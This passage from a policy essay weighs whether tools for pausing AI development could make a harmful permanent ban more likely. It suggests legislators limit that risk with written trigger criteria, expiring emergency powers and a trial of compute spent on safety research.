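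The tools could also make a bad restriction easier to impose. If building them created a 1 percent chance that a government would permanently ban safe AI, the cost in the example would rise by 1 and the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 2.3 percent. Winter and Bullock may be too confident here, because they count mainly the money and the effect on innovation, which they expect to be negligible.

Legislators can reduce both dangers when they fund the tools. They can write down which test results would start a pause, so that using it doesn't depend entirely on who is in office, and give the emergency power an expiry date, so that each use needs a new vote to continue. They could also practise first, as the AI Futures Project suggests, with a small trial in which companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on published safety research. The trial would show whether auditors can check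 such a rule, and would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a pause.
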